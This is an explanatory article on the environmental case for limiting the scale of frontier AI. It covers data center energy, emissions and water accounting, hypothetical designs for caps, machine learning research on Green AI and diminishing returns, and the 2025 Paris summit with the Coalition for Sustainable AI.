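# Environmental arguments for limiting the scale of frontier AI

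## What would be limited, and how AI's footprint is counted

Environmental campaigners, some machine learning researchers and a growing number of lawmakers argue that governments should restrict how large frontier AI models grow, or how many data centers companies build for them. Their reasons are the electricity, water and materials that the largest AI systems use, and the pollution they cause. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and usually among those that took the most computation to train. Many opponents of these limits accept that AI harms the environment but doubt that limiting its scale is the right response.

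The question became political in the United States during 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, students in Memphis, Tennessee, spoke at a public meeting against gas turbines that Elon Musk's xAI proposed to run at its data center there. By October, Goldman (2025) was reporting on the local politics of such sites and their energy in *Huge AI data centers are turning local elections into fights*. Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) counted at least 11 states with proposals to restrict or ban data center development between late 2025 and early April 2026. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction nationwide, and in July New York halted large new sites.

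Five companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in US data centers in 2026 (Levy, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*, 2026). Their search for large tracts took them into rural areas, where ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing them over drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. In the November midterms, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Some of the opposition has little to do with the environment. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates and job creation alongside water use. But when Gallup asked about reasons for opposition, strain on resources ranked first, and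 half of respondents mentioned the environment (McDowell News, *Data center politics*).

### Compute, power and energy

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the word also covers the hardware that supplies it. Training uses compute in intense episodes. A single request to a finished model takes far less, but users send billions of requests a day, which is why *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes inference as increasingly the main part of AI's operational footprint.

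Much of the computing also goes into experiments that never reach a user. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the whole development of Olmo 3, a family of fairly small open models. Trial settings, failed runs and comparisons took 82% of the 8.34 million hours of chip time, and the final training runs took the rest. The pattern seems to hold at the frontier too, since the paper cites a separate estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs took 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies.

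Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total used over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or, for countries, terawatt-hours (a million MWh). Laws usually define a large data center by its power. New York's threshold is 50 MW, according to *New York freezes new data centres for a year* (Stanciuc, 2026). Calculating a site's emissions from its power also requires knowing how long it runs and where its electricity comes from.

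### From power to emissions

The standard calculation, as *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) sets it out, has two steps:

- energy ≈ power of the computing equipment × running time × PUE
- carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment, so it includes cooling and other overhead. Morrison and colleagues used a PUE of 1.2 for their site.

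A site that draws 100 MW, including overhead, continuously for 90 days would use 100 × 24 × 90 = 216,000 MWh, almost 18 times the energy used for all of Olmo 3. At 0.35 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, it would emit about 75,600 tonnes. If the 100 MW covered only the computing equipment, a PUE of 1.2 would raise emissions to about 90,700 tonnes.

Estimates of AI's energy use can depend heavily on what they include. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated that a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the AI chips at the most efficient sites. The figure rose to 0.24 watt-hours when they covered the whole fleet and added host machines, idle capacity and overhead. Neither figure includes training.

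The 0.35 tonnes is the US average for 2023, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) list of regional grid rates, *Summary Data* (2025). Other grids have very different rates, and the table takes these from the EPA, the French grid operator RTE and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Grid | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | Emissions from 216,000 MWh (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2025 (RTE) | 0.0196 | 4,200 |
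| Upstate New York, 2023 (EPA) | 0.109 | 23,600 |
| European average, 2025 (RTE) | 0.175 | 37,800 |
| US average, 2023 (EPA) | 0.35 | 75,600 |
| World average, 2025 (IEA) | 0.435 | 94,000 |
| Wisconsin area (subregion MROE), 2023 (EPA) | 0.636 | 137,000 |

The same computing thus emits more than 30 times as much around Wisconsin as in France.

These are all average rates, which assign a site its proportional share of the grid's emissions. The effect of a limit depends on which power plants would run less if the site drew nothing. Wind farms and nuclear plants mostly run regardless, while gas and coal plants adjust. For US plants outside this steady baseload, Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid (non-baseload)* (2026) gives 0.74 tonnes per MWh, about twice the average. At that rate, the example comes to about 160,000 tonnes. This is a short-run figure, since over several years new demand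 also changes which plants get built. Recent US data are consistent with the concern that data centers increase fossil generation, but don't settle it. Power-sector emissions rose 4% in 2025 and coal generation rose 13%, according to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), but the agency attributes higher generation to manufacturing and a hot summer as well as data centers.

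### Purchased electricity and manufactured hardware

Companies report the emissions from their electricity in two ways, which can give very different results. The location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method is based on the electricity the company buys, so a contract for wind or solar power lowers its reported emissions even if the local grid burns coal. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most corporate accounts follow, requires both wherever contract information exists, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains.

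Elsworth and colleagues give Google's 2024 emissions rates as 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 by market. At those rates, the 100 MW example would count as about 74,500 tonnes by location or 20,300 by market. For 2025, Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's parent, Alphabet, shows 15.15 million tonnes by location and 2.82 million by market. Nearly all of the difference arises in North America and Europe. In the Asia-Pacific region, the purchases barely change the total.

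Critics consider the lower figure misleading. One, quoted by Computer Weekly on Google's 2024 figures, said that clean energy bought elsewhere serves to "obscure real emissions". Defenders usually reply that such contracts help pay for new wind and solar plants. Timing matters too, because annual matching lets a company count solar power generated at noon against electricity it used at midnight. The GHG Protocol proposed that large organizations match their purchases hour by hour, from sources that could plausibly deliver to them. Support was low, especially among companies, and in July 2026 the Protocol's board asked for further work on several alternative methods. The location-based figure is the better starting point for judging a limit because it reflects the grid that supplies the site. But it is an average, and shows little about which power plants change their output when demand changes.

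Operational emissions come from running equipment, and embodied emissions come from making the chips, servers and buildings. The embodied share looks small in some accounts and very large in others. Morrison and colleagues attribute 172 of Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes to hardware, about 4%, and *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) uses 2.8% for inference. Alphabet's 2025 accounts include a 9-million-tonne line that is nearly all capital goods, mostly servers, network equipment and buildings. That line is roughly three times the company's market-based operational emissions.

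Accounting conventions explain much of this gap. The Olmo estimate covers only the processors and spreads the emissions from making them over four years. Corporate accounts include equipment and buildings and count their emissions in the year of purchase, and 2025 was a year of heavy building. The comparison also leaves out most of Alphabet's electricity emissions because it uses the market-based method. The hardware estimates are all imprecise because chip makers do not disclose the data.

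The same conventions explain why two reports about Google's 2025 emissions seem to contradict each other. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that the company's emissions reached a record. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* reported that its operational emissions fell 2% while its electricity use rose 37%. Operational emissions include direct emissions and purchased energy but exclude the supply chain, where there was a large rise. The intensity of Google's data centers, meaning their impact per unit of computing, also fell that year, but their total impact grew because the amount of computing grew faster than intensity fell.

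### Water

A data center withdraws water from a river, an aquifer or a public supply, and consumes the part it does not return, most of which evaporates. Alphabet withdrew 14,689 million gallons in 2025, discharged 3,820 million and consumed the remaining 10,869 million. Consumption is the better guide to local scarcity, as *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) points out. The two measures can differ greatly. Many older coal and nuclear plants, for example, withdraw very large amounts of river water, pass it through once and return most of it.

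AI's water use includes water for power plants and chip factories as well as for data center cooling. Olmo 3's site used closed-loop cooling that consumed no water, so all of its operational water use came from power generation, at 1.29 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 100 MW example consumes about 279 million liters. Google's sites average 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing for cooling alone, not counting the water used to generate their electricity. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that power plants can use more water than cooling does, while wind and solar need almost no water to run.

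Unlike a tonne of CO2, which warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, a liter of water matters more in a dry basin than in a wet one. In water-scarce New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) estimates that location can cut a US data center's water footprint by about half or more than quadruple it. Morrison and colleagues conclude that water policy should target cooling systems and power sources rather than AI workloads. On this evidence, water use is a stronger reason to control where and how companies build data centers than to restrict the size of models.

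### What a limit could bind

Proposals to limit AI can restrict the compute used for a single model, the construction of data centers, total energy use or emissions, or what AI is used for. Any one of these can be restricted without restricting the others. The cases below are hypothetical, except for New York's.

Suppose a law caps any single training run at 10^26 FLOP. Each of Olmo 3's main training chips drew about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a 100 MW site could power about 80,000 of them. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for that chip, a 90-day run would use about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the cap. If the developer instead trained three smaller models for 30 days each, every run would be legal, but the site would use the same 216,000 MWh. The cap would not limit inference, and it would also miss most of the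 development work unless it counted experiments together.

New York's halt applies to new sites of 50 MW or more but sets no limit on the model that a company may train at an existing site. The company can still build in another state, which is known as leakage.

A cap on emissions may limit neither models nor buildings. If a company were allowed 50,000 tonnes over the 90 days, the run would exceed that limit on the average US grid but stay well below it in upstate New York. If the law accepted market-based figures, Google's 2024 clean-energy purchases would bring the run under the cap without moving any servers. An energy cap of, say, 150,000 MWh would stop the run on any grid.

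Suppose a law bans AI-generated video in advertising. The developer still trains the same model in the same building and stops only the inference used to make those ads. Energy use falls if the chips then sit idle, but hardly falls if other customers use them.

### The environmental case in four premises

The argument for a cap needs four steps:

1. Scaling up AI causes serious environmental harm.
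2. The harm exceeds what AI's benefits justify, or what a fixed ecological limit allows.
3. Milder measures will not bring the harm within those bounds.
4. The proposed limit would reduce it.

The argument for disclosure or efficiency rules depends only on premise 1. If the harm is serious, it makes sense to measure and reduce it even when AI's benefits are much larger. The argument for a cap depends on all four premises, so someone who accepts three of them can still reject the cap.

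Premise 2 contains two standards. One weighs benefits against harms, so a large enough gain in medicine, for instance, could outweigh the emissions. The other sets a fixed limit that no benefit can justify exceeding. Supporters of a fixed limit often appeal to planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on how much pressure humans can put on the climate, water and other Earth systems before risks rise. They then need to explain why AI, rather than aviation or beef, should shrink to keep the total within those boundaries.

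The dispute over milder measures is largely about clean electricity. Moving the example from an average US grid to the French one cuts its emissions by about 94%, which seems a strong reason to regulate the power supply rather than scale. Supporters of limits on scale reply that clean power is scarce, and a data center that takes it may leave other users with gas and coal. A temporary moratorium needs less justification here than a permanent cap, because its supporters can say they need time to find out whether the harm is excessive and whether ordinary rules would contain it.

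They still have to show that the halt reduces harm while it lasts, which depends on what happens to the computing it blocks. A company that drops the 100 MW project avoids its emissions, but moving the project from upstate New York to the Wisconsin area would raise them from about 23,600 tonnes to about 137,000, at average grid emission rates.

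## The case from machine learning researchers against ever larger models

The case against scale began with machine learning researchers, who from 2019 onward estimated what it cost to train large models and asked whether the results were worth it. They mostly wanted colleagues to report energy use and value efficiency, and hardly any proposed a legal limit. Campaigners for limits still draw on this work for their first two premises, that scaling causes serious harm and that its benefits don't justify the harm.

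### The first estimates

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, ran well-known language models for up to a day each and measured the hardware's power draw. They multiplied this by the developers' published training times, added 58% for cooling and other overhead, and converted the total to emissions using the US average rate. They estimated that training BERT, a Google language model, emitted about 650 kilograms of CO2, which they compared to a flight across the United States.

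The paper became famous for its much larger estimate for neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best. Strubell and colleagues estimated that one such search at Google had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, including fuel. The search raised the best score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a scale that compares machine output with human translations. They estimated that renting the computing for that gain would cost $150,000 or more.

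Strubell and colleagues also went through the logs of one of their own projects. Training a single model took about 120 hours of chip time, but over six months they ran 4,789 training jobs, totaling about 240,000 hours. Strubell later helped find the same pattern in the development of Olmo 3.

The paper ends with three requests. Researchers should report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings, so that others can weigh accuracy against cost. Governments should fund shared computing centers for academics. Industry and universities should give priority to efficient algorithms and hardware. Shared centers could well increase total computing, but the paper was partly about who could afford to do research, and it argued for more access to compute.

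Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed a new standard for judging research. They used "Red AI" for work that buys better results with massive computing, and noted that the compute behind leading results had grown 300,000-fold in six years. In a sample of 60 papers from three top conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each one aimed at better accuracy. At two of the conferences, only 10% and 20% argued for a gain in efficiency. The cost of a result, in their formula, is proportional to three quantities multiplied together:

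- cost ∝ E × D × H

The computation needed to produce a machine learning result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments. A team that doubles all three therefore uses eight times as much computation.

Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers to report the total number of floating point operations used to produce a result, including tuning experiments, and to show how accuracy changes with computing budget. They preferred operations to emissions because emissions depend on the local grid, which makes models hard to compare. They also asked reviewers to credit efficiency as a contribution, and encouraged organizations to keep releasing trained models so that others need not repeat the work. They proposed Green AI as an option and "not an exclusive mandate", because they thought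 Red AI had also produced valuable results. Researchers still cite their definition of Green AI more than any other, according to *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review of the field that grew out of their paper.

### Who pays and who gains

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used Strubell's energy figures, without making new measurements, and asked who suffers the environmental harm. They argued that most language technology serves people who are already well off, while climate damage reaches marginalized communities first. Their examples were the residents of the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, and 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan. Developers were not building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

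This argument about fairness applies to almost any emissions from rich countries. The complaint specific to language models is that the people harmed could not use them in their own language. Better models in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, would address that complaint but would not reduce flooding there.

The paper also considers the objection that moving away from larger models might hurt deaf people, a group the authors wanted to protect, because larger language models had helped to improve speech recognition and therefore automatic captions. The authors replied that the largest models were usually too slow for live captioning, and that researchers could look for other ways to improve it.

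"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender and colleagues, asks researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before starting a project and to include energy efficiency when they evaluate models. It recommends "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also recommends that datasets be no larger than their creators can document. This is the closest the paper comes to a limit on size, but the purpose is to expose bias and other problems in the data, and researchers would apply it themselves. The subtitle asks whether language models can be too big, but the paper gives no maximum size. It discusses the law only by asking whether policy could effectively regulate how people use such models.

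Google fired Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors criticized the open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI, for reasons related to the AI safety debate.

### Diminishing returns

All these papers suggest that developers pay more and more for each gain. For many tasks, a model's error falls roughly as a power of the compute that goes into it:

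- error ≈ k × C^(−a)

If a model's error rate is proportional to C^(−a), where C is training compute, halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. For example, if a is 0.25 and a training run that uses 1,000 MWh gives an error rate of 20%, reducing the error to 10% takes 16 times the compute. On the same hardware, that run would use 16,000 MWh.

| Error rate | Energy for the run (MWh) | Extra energy for the last five points (MWh) |
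|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | – |
| 15% | 3,160 | 2,160 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 12,840 |
| 5% | 256,000 | 240,000 |

Each step removes five percentage points of error. The second step costs about six times as much as the first, and the third almost 19 times as much as the second. The final run uses more electricity than a 100 MW site does in 90 days.

Real exponents can be much smaller. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the compute. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) puts the exponent for large models on classification tasks close to zero. In an image recognition example from Schwartz and colleagues, one network used almost 35% more operations than another for a gain of 0.5% in accuracy.

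The table's figures apply only if technology does not improve. If better chips and algorithms cut the energy needed for any given result a hundredfold, the 5% model would take 2,560 MWh, less than the table's figure for the 15% model. Google's researchers based their reply on gains of this kind.

### Google's correction

The month after *Stochastic Parrots* appeared, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the emissions of the architecture search at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 284 tonnes Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Nearly all of Patterson's team worked at Google and had access to its records. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search tested each design on the full-size task, but it used a small stand-in, so their estimate of the computing was 18.7 times too high. They had also assumed older graphics chips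 in an average data center, which accounts for roughly another factor of five.

Journalists and other researchers had also mistaken the emissions from the one-time search for those from training a single model. Training the medium-sized model that the search produced emitted about 2.4 kilograms.

The correction is convincing, but it applies to one figure. For ordinary training of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, the Google team estimated energy use of 316 kilowatt-hours on the same type of chip in an average US data center, compared with Strubell's 201. They also estimated that OpenAI used 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3 in 2020, emitting 552 tonnes. Within about a year of Strubell's paper, training a real model had emitted nearly twice as much as her mistaken estimate. Patterson and colleagues compared GPT-3's emissions to those from about three round trips of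 a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

The two sides disagreed much less about remedies. Patterson and colleagues endorsed the earlier calls to publish energy use and to make efficiency a criterion for accepting papers. They pointed out that the mistake happened because the developers of the search had not reported its energy use, so outsiders had to guess it.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) object to *Green AI*'s proposal to count operations. They explain that fetching a number from main memory can take about 6,000 times as much energy as a simple arithmetic operation. One automated search found faster models that used 2.4 times as many operations. Any law that caps training FLOP for the sake of the environment has the same problem, because two runs under the same cap can use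 quite different amounts of energy.

### The forecast of a plateau

The 2022 paper is best known for its forecast, which starts from four practices:

- Efficient model designs cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10.
- Chips built for machine learning deliver 2 to 5 times as much performance per watt.
- Cloud data centers use 1.4 to 2 times less energy than in-house ones.
- Sites with the cleanest electricity cut emissions by a factor of 5 to 10.

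Together, these practices cut emissions by a factor of 70 to 1,000. In the paper's main example, the energy needed to train a translation model of the same quality fell 83-fold between 2017 and 2021, and emissions fell 747-fold. Patterson and colleagues predicted that if everyone in machine learning adopted the practices, the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade.

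They also reported that machine learning took 10% to 15% of Google's energy in one sampled week each April from 2019 to 2021. They called this reassuring, but Google's total energy use rose 26% between 2019 and 2020, from 12.2 to 15.4 terawatt-hours. A steady share of that total means machine learning's energy use was growing at a similar rate.

An early check of the forecast was inconclusive. *Counting Carbon* (2023) covered 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions within each task. Machine translation emissions peaked in 2019 and then fell. Later evidence goes against the forecast. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated the footprint of 234 notable models and found that training energy and emissions grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025.

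Their figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 32,800 MWh, about 25 times the figure for GPT-3. They attribute about 12,200 tonnes of CO2 to its electricity and another 3,300 to making the hardware, which Patterson and colleagues had left out. These are rough estimates. Only about a quarter of the models in the database came with enough information, and for one model, BLOOM, the method gave 220 tonnes when published figures were 50 to 80. But an error of that size could not produce the trend.

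The forecast by Patterson and colleagues was conditional, and the decade isn't over. But developers did adopt much more efficient chips, and the models they trained on them used more energy. Morand and colleagues found in a simulation that emissions would still have risen if the carbon intensity of the electricity behind every model had fallen by 25% every year from 2019. The forecast was right that a model of fixed quality would take less energy to train, but developers did not hold quality fixed. Morand and colleagues see this as a rebound effect, in which efficiency encourages extra use.

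### The attack on "bigger is better"

By 2024 the critics were questioning the benefits of scale as well as objecting to its costs. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) plotted performance against size or running time for six kinds of task and found that the gains tended to level off. A model of about one gigabyte did well at marking organs in medical scans, and 0.7 gigabytes was enough for detecting objects in photographs. For tables of business data, an older method based on decision trees was more accurate and faster than neural networks. The paper also cites an estimate, based on 1,527 research papers, that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, would take 567 times more compute.

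Machine learning researchers who oppose ever larger models base part of their environmental argument on inference. General-purpose models use more energy per request than models built for one task, so it is wasteful to use a chatbot for a job that a small classifier can do. The researchers calculated from the energy per request and ChatGPT's 10 million daily users at the time that inference would use more energy than training within a few weeks of commercial use. They also made the political argument that the expense of scale concentrates control over AI in a few companies.

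Varoquaux and colleagues asked the research community to adopt three norms:

- Value research on small systems, and compare every large one with simpler baselines.
- Report compute, energy and memory for both training and inference.
- Stop asking authors for extra experiments that cost more than the ones they have already run.

They do not propose a cap, and they list the compute thresholds in US and EU rules as one sign that policymakers wrongly equate size with power and danger. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from their work that scaling should be neither the default nor discouraged in every case.

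### What later progress does to the argument

*AI Scaling* (2025), a position paper, went further and argued that scaling up was approaching its practical limits. Progress since then has gone against that view. By 2026, large models were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes AI's recent success to larger models, more data and more compute, including the compute a model uses while working on an answer. It says scaling could continue for a few more orders of magnitude.

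These results are compatible with diminishing returns, because a small fall in error can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, completes the proof 37% of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 61%. The longest proof it can finish half the time also doubles, from about 69 steps to 138. With the exponent in the table, every such doubling takes 16 times the compute, but the length of the proofs has no upper bound, unlike an accuracy score, which can't go above 100%.

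Whether the largest models keep their advantage depends on how performance is measured. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best, because extra compute improves the leading models less and less. If so, society would lose little in the long run by capping the largest models. Their mathematical model assumes a fixed goal, predicting the next piece of text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares the chance of completing a task of fixed length with the length of task that a model can manage. On the second measure, a lead in compute need not fade.

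The broad claim that increasing scale brings little improvement no longer holds for the hardest problems. It still seems right for many ordinary ones, such as detecting objects in photographs, and those don't need a frontier model. The theorems weaken the premise that AI's benefits are too small to justify its harm, but they don't settle how much pollution a given benefit is worth. They also don't resolve Bender and colleagues' complaint about distribution, since anyone can use a published theorem, while the harm from generating the electricity used to produce it is concentrated in particular places.

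### From reporting to politics

Most developers still do not report their models' environmental footprint, although this was the mildest of the researchers' requests and Google's own researchers supported it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined more than two million repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that fewer than 0.2% disclosed any environmental footprint. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that Meta was the only large US technology company to disclose anything about the environmental impact of building its models. Meta reported training emissions of 1,999 tonnes based on the local grid, and zero after counting its clean energy purchases. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that the industry had been disclosing less over time.

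This record partly supports the third premise, that milder measures won't be enough. Researchers spent years asking for voluntary disclosure and got little of it. Mandatory reporting and legally binding efficiency standards could still work.

Some researchers have since moved from professional norms to politics. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) challenge the market pressures they blame for uncontrolled growth in AI, a broader target than the reporting habits Strubell criticized in 2019. *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further. It argues that it is "hard to see why such systems should exist at all" and calls for the public to negotiate the question collectively, preferably without the AI industry taking part.

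## The Paris summit of 2025: a coalition for sustainable AI and a demand for limits

The Paris summit of February 10 and 11, 2025, was the first in a series of government summits on AI to discuss the technology's energy use. The series had begun in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, as a meeting on AI safety. France, the host, and two UN agencies launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose members support better measurement and cleaner AI but take on no obligations. Days earlier, about a hundred civil society groups had published *Within Bounds*, a statement asking governments to cap the energy demand of data centers. The coalition and the civil society groups both wanted AI to respect "planetary boundaries", but they had very different views of what that required.

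### The declaration, the money and the safety complaint

At the end of the AI Action Summit (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a declaration with six priorities, one of which is "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet". The signatories said they had shared knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable AI systems, and they welcomed a new observatory at the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. They set no target for energy, emissions or water.

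Much of the news from Paris was about new data centers. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, including a campus of up to one gigawatt (1,000 MW) with money from the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion across the EU. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, about 40 times what the 100 MW site in the first section's example uses in 90 days.

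Macron contrasted Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", meaning that France already had clean electricity to offer. The campus would emit about 172,000 tonnes of CO2 a year at France's average emissions rate for electricity in 2025, compared with 3.8 million tonnes at the world average. If such a site is going to be built somewhere, France is a good place for it. But the French average understates the emissions the campus would cause, because France exports surplus electricity, and power used by the campus can no longer replace gas or coal power in neighboring countries.

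Safety researchers had a different complaint. The declaration's signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised more work on transparency and on "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only specific danger they named. They also left out the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had led for this series of summits and published less than two weeks before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Bengio said much the same. The British government, which like the United States declined to sign, objected that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security.

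The wording of the declaration supports the researchers' account. It is less clear that the environment had replaced safety, since the signatories imposed no obligations on AI companies in either area. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in a collection for the Carnegie Endowment, trace a longer shift in the summits' focus from safety to "impact", the theme India chose for the next summit.

### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

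France launched the Coalition on February 11 with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Everyone who joins endorses a "shared vision", which the Coalition for Sustainable AI printed in its founding paper. Part of it concerns using AI for the environment, for example to run power grids or monitor deforestation. The rest concerns AI's own footprint, and members support:

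- common methods for measuring AI's environmental impact
- analysis of the whole life cycle, from mining to electronic waste
- frameworks for companies to report the impact of their products
- research into algorithms that need less computation and data
- infrastructure in line with global environmental commitments

The founders warn that AI's footprint could exceed planetary boundaries and "pose a limit to the deployment of AI at scale". They want to reduce the footprint partly so that deployment can continue.

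Under its founding paper, the Coalition sits outside international law and involves no binding commitment. Data Center Dynamics reported that there was no financial commitment either. Members do not have to endorse the projects the Coalition lists.

Official counts of the founding partners differ. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), first published on February 11, gives 91 partners and ten countries. UNEP's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) has the same Paris dateline but appeared on February 17, and gives over 100 partners and eleven countries. Both put the number of technology companies at 37. The French minister's figure also rises between the two versions, from more than 80 members to more than 90, so organizations were probably still signing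 up while officials revised the text.

The corporate members included the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, IBM, the French AI developer Mistral, China's Baidu, and the utilities EDF and Engie. The day after the launch, *Coalition for Sustainable AI Shows Promise* (Panettieri, 2025) listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, OpenAI, Anthropic and the United States government as missing. In June 2026 none of these companies appeared by name on the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Members & Supporters* page. Google has not joined, but one of its employees contributed to the Coalition's first document on standards, and the company later supplied a model for a competition.

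This is a serious gap in a voluntary coalition. Nvidia can make its chips more efficient, but the cloud companies decide how many to install and where to run them.

### What the Coalition has done since

The Coalition for Sustainable AI had some of its first results ready for the summit, including a position paper on AI's environmental impact and a contest in energy-efficient AI that drew more than 60 teams. By 2026 it had about 220 members. Its online hub listed 25 projects to reduce AI's footprint and 41 that use AI for environmental purposes.

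Its most substantial technical work is on standards. For the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, experts updated a joint approach that they had first published in Paris. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) brings together the international standards bodies ISO, IEEE and ITU, which were at risk of writing conflicting rules. The experts set out seven areas of work:

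1. common indicators and reporting
2. methods for assessing direct impacts
3. good practice for reducing them
4. management systems, to help an organization decide whether to start, keep or retire an AI system
5. methods for assessing indirect effects, including the rebound effect
6. new indicators, possibly for noise and biodiversity
7. training in how to understand and use the results

They want developers to report the environmental impact of training and inference, both as totals that fit into company accounts and per unit of work, such as a token (a short piece of text). A company could then include the models it rents in its own inventory, and a customer could compare two systems.

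The experts acknowledge that it is hard to assign failed and intermediate training runs to a particular system. Such development work can take most of the chip time, as it did for Olmo 3. Most AI also shares buildings and hardware with other computing. The experts recommend dividing the shared impact by a stated method and publishing the assumptions, rather than leaving it out. They also acknowledge that nobody has to follow a standard just because it exists.

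The fourth area comes closest to restraint, because the experts want organizations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, though each organization still makes the choice.

France, India, UNESCO and the Coalition also used the New Delhi summit to launch a contest in model compression, which makes a finished model smaller and cheaper to run. Under the rules of the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Resilient AI Challenge*, the winner in each category was the compressed model that used the least energy while staying above a set accuracy. Organizers measured every entry on the same hardware. The consultancy Wavestone (2026), which won the text category, reported a 45% "resource optimization". If that means 45% less energy per request, an 82% rise in requests would cancel the saving.

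Governments kept to voluntary measures as well. *People, Planet, Progress*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, had urged them to use the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi to bring AI computing into international climate frameworks. The summit's declaration instead stressed energy-efficient AI and recognized a set of voluntary principles. The United States and Britain both endorsed this declaration.

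According to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*, the UN Environment Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in December 2025, following a proposal by Kenya, a founding member of the Coalition. The resolution gave UNEP a clear mandate to work on the subject. The EU co-sponsored it, but the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* calls the final text "less ambitious than what we had hoped for".

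In November 2026, ITU and the Turkish presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. Governments that sign it can choose from a list of further commitments, such as gradually requiring clean power for AI, but the pledge is voluntary and creates "no new obligations". ITU (2026) promises a yearly review of progress until 2030.

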